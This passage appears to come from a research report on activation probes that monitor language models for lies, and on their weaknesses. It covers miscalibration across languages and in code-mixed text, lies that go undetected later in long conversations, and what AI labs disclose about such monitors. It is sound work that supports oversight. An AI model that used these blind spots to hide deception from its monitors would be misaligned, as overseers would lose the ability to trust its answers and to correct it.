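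Examples in one language may also help in another. Aziz and colleagues added data from one low-resource language to their classifier and tested it on the others. For Gemma, the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.912 on the same language and 0.908 on the others. For Llama, it fell from 0.804 to 0.628.

A developer could also translate each user's message into English, have the model answer in English, and translate the answer back. The probe then reads activations from the model's own English response. But the translator may add or remove a misleading implication after the probe has run. The developer would also need to check the English threshold on translated requests, which can differ from ordinary English ones.

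| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves unfixed |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for each language | Hundreds of honest responses per language | A wrong direction, a weaker signal, an unknown miss rate |
| Centring by language | Representative responses and the right mean for each new one | The same problems, plus changes in spread |
| Pooled training | Labelled lies and honest responses in many languages | Languages left out, and possibly the thresholds |
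| Translation into English | Two translations for every exchange | Translation errors and new kinds of English text |

Another option is to send cases where the probe is uncertain to a language model that reads the text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this for about 8% of cases and got fewer errors than with either monitor alone, though the uncertainty in their estimates was large. In a new language, the second model could dismiss many false alarms, but it wouldn't check lies that the probe had confidently scored as honest.

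### Text in more than one language

Separate thresholds for each language work only if each response is in one language. Suppose Hindi raises all scores by 1 and an even mixture of Hindi and English raises them by 0.5. The English threshold would then flag 3.4% of honest mixed responses. The Hindi threshold would flag only 0.2%, but it would catch 88% of lies instead of 95%.

Real mixed text may not fall halfway between the two languages. If the probe reads only the last token, the shift could depend on the language of the last few words. The safest approach is probably to treat mixed text as a separate language and calibrate on real examples. The high AUROCs for Hinglish don't show where to set the threshold.

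A model may also reason in English and then answer in Hindi. If the probe's score is averaged over both, it will depend partly on how long the reasoning is. Scoring the reasoning and the answer separately avoids this, but an honest response can then trigger a false alarm on either part. If each part has a 1% false positive rate, the combined rate can reach 2%.

The Hindi answer may also need its own calibration. The model attends to the English reasoning while it writes the answer, so the activations may differ from those for a Hindi answer without reasoning. The honest sample should have the same combination of languages as the responses the monitor will score.

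### Long conversations

A lie can become harder for a probe to detect as a conversation continues. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens trained truth probes on single statements, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B. The probes worked well on short invented conversations that ended with a false claim by the assistant, but very poorly when more conversation followed the claim. Training probes on short conversations didn't solve the problem.

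Ichmoukhamedov and Martens's probes read only the last token, which may carry little information about an earlier claim once the conversation has moved on. Ending every conversation with the same instruction to look for lies greatly improved transfer from short to long conversations, though accuracy on some short ones fell slightly. An instruction to count letters helped less but still improved transfer, so part of the benefit came from giving every conversation the same ending. A fixed English ending might also reduce differences between languages, but they didn't test this.

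Averaging over all tokens has a different weakness, because a long harmless passage can drown out a short harmful one. Kramár and colleagues tested probes for cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Probe | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
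| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

A monitor that takes the highest score from many windows could also produce more false positives in some languages, because responses with more tokens have more windows. Balani and Panda found that, for each word of the English original, Qwen's tokeniser produces 8.19 tokens in the Telugu translation but only 1.07 in the Mandarin one, so the same response is nearly eight times as long in Telugu. If a monitor flagged 1% of honest Mandarin responses and its windows were independent, the extra windows alone would raise the rate to about 7.4% in Telugu. Neighbouring windows overlap in content, so the real increase would probably be smaller.

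False alarms also build up over repeated checks. If a monitor flags a share $p$ of honest responses independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ responses is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If errors are independent, a conversation with ten honest responses has a 9.6% chance of at least one false positive when the false positive rate per response, $p$, is 1%, and a 62% chance when a language shift has raised $p$ to 9.2%. A developer who promises a 1% false positive rate should therefore say whether it applies to responses or whole conversations.

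### What laboratories disclose

AI labs already use activation monitors, mostly to catch misuse by users. Work by Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini. Their main results break down error rates by prompt length, number of turns and type of attack, but not by language. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6.

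*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 that reads activations from all layers. At its threshold, the probe has a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT in many languages. This overall rate doesn't show how often the probe would refuse conversations in any particular language.

Anthropic also appears to have used an automated pipeline to search samples of training transcripts for internal features associated with deception, reward hacking and other concerns, according to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The pipeline flagged activations at the 99th percentile. If that threshold is set across all languages together, text in a language that raises the scores will be flagged disproportionately often.

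An overall false positive rate can hide large differences between languages or tasks. If 95% of honest responses are in English, with a false positive rate of 1%, and the other 5% are in a language with a rate of 9.2%, the overall rate is 1.4%. In Gao's agent tests, a monitor that used text and information about the task, but no activations, had an overall rate of 2.67%. Both of its false alarms came from tasks involving the messaging service Slack, where the rate was 14.29%.

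### What a developer could claim

After a successful test in Hindi, a developer could report how often, at a stated threshold, the monitor flags honest Hindi responses and misses Hindi lies. The claim should give the model version, the kinds of lies, the length of the responses and the uncertainty in both error rates. For example, a monitor that catches all 100 lies in a test and raises no alarm on 50 honest responses could still miss up to 3% of such lies and have a false positive rate of up to 5.8%, each at 95% confidence.

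Gao distinguishes three claims that need increasingly strong evidence. A good AUROC on new data shows the activations contain usable information. To claim the probe adds something, a developer must compare it with a good monitor that sees the same text. To claim it works as an alarm, the developer also needs a threshold fixed in advance, enough examples of both classes, and acceptable error rates on new data. None of Gao's four test settings met this last standard, and none involved a change of language.

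A probe that succeeds in Hindi may still fail in Bengali, or on kinds of lies that the test left out. It may also be detecting something that usually accompanies deception rather than deception itself. If the developer has measured only false alarms in Hindi, a month without alarms is no evidence that the model has been honest with its Hindi-speaking users.
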